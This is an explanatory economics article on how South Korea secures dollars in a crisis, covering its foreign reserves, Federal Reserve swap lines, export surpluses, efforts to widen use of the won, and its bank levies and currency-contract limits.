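Korea needs dollars in a crisis because its banks and companies have dollar debts and foreigners who sell Korean shares usually want dollars. The Bank of Korea held about $430 billion of foreign reserves at the end of 2025. It can sell these reserves to slow a fall in the won, but investors may panic if they see them shrinking fast. In 2008, the reserves fell by almost a quarter in eight months.

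A swap line can help more quickly. One central bank lends its currency to another, takes the other's currency as security, and reverses the exchange later at the same rate. On 30 October 2008 Korea announced a 30 billion dollar line with the US Federal Reserve, and the dollar fell from 1,427 won to 1,250 in a day. A 60 billion dollar line in 2020 also calmed the market, although Korean banks borrowed only about 20 billion from it. That line expired at the end of 2021, but since then the Bank of Korea has been able to borrow dollars from the Fed against the US government bonds it holds.

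Strong exports helped lift the current account surplus to 340.7 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. The Bank credits the surplus with keeping the won steady while foreigners sold shares. An AI bust would shrink that surplus and frighten foreign investors at the same time. Korea would then depend more on its reserves and on the Fed, which can refuse to offer a new swap line.

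### Should more foreigners use the won?

Rogoff praised the Korean government's efforts to get foreigners to use the won more. He told the seminar that this could save a lot of money and give Korea some protection, and that modern technology had made it much cheaper.

Korean companies do most of their foreign trade in dollars. In 2024 they priced less than 3% of their exports in won. A Korean firm that sells to Vietnam therefore usually receives dollars, and each side pays a bank to convert currency. The government has been making the won easier to trade by extending market hours, and it plans to allow round-the-clock trading from July 2026.

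The protection comes mainly from borrowing in won. A company that owes 100 million dollars needs 132 billion won to repay it at the exchange rate of 4 December. If the won fell to 1,550 to the dollar, it would need 155 billion. If it had instead borrowed 132 billion won from a foreign lender, it would still owe 132 billion won, and the lender would lose about 15% in dollars.

However, that lender would have a reason to sell early. If the won were used more widely, more foreigners would hold assets that they might all try to sell at once. Speculators abroad could also borrow won and sell them more easily. Malaysia shut down offshore trading in its currency in 1998 to stop this kind of speculation. But foreigners can already bet against the won through contracts that pay out in dollars, so restricting offshore use of the won gives only limited protection.

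Korea would probably see larger outflows but suffer less from each of them, as long as its banks did not rely on short-term dollar loans. In 2008 the banks did rely on such loans, and foreign lenders refused to renew them. Korea limited banks' currency contracts in 2010 and put a levy on their foreign borrowing in 2011. Bruno and Shin (2014), in *Assessing Macroprudential Policies*, found that flows of money into Korea afterwards became less sensitive to global conditions than flows into comparable countries, though Shin was assessing rules he had helped design as a presidential adviser.

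The rules are useful only if governments keep them when dollars are scarce. At the end of 2025, when the won was weak, the government suspended the levy for six months to attract more dollars.
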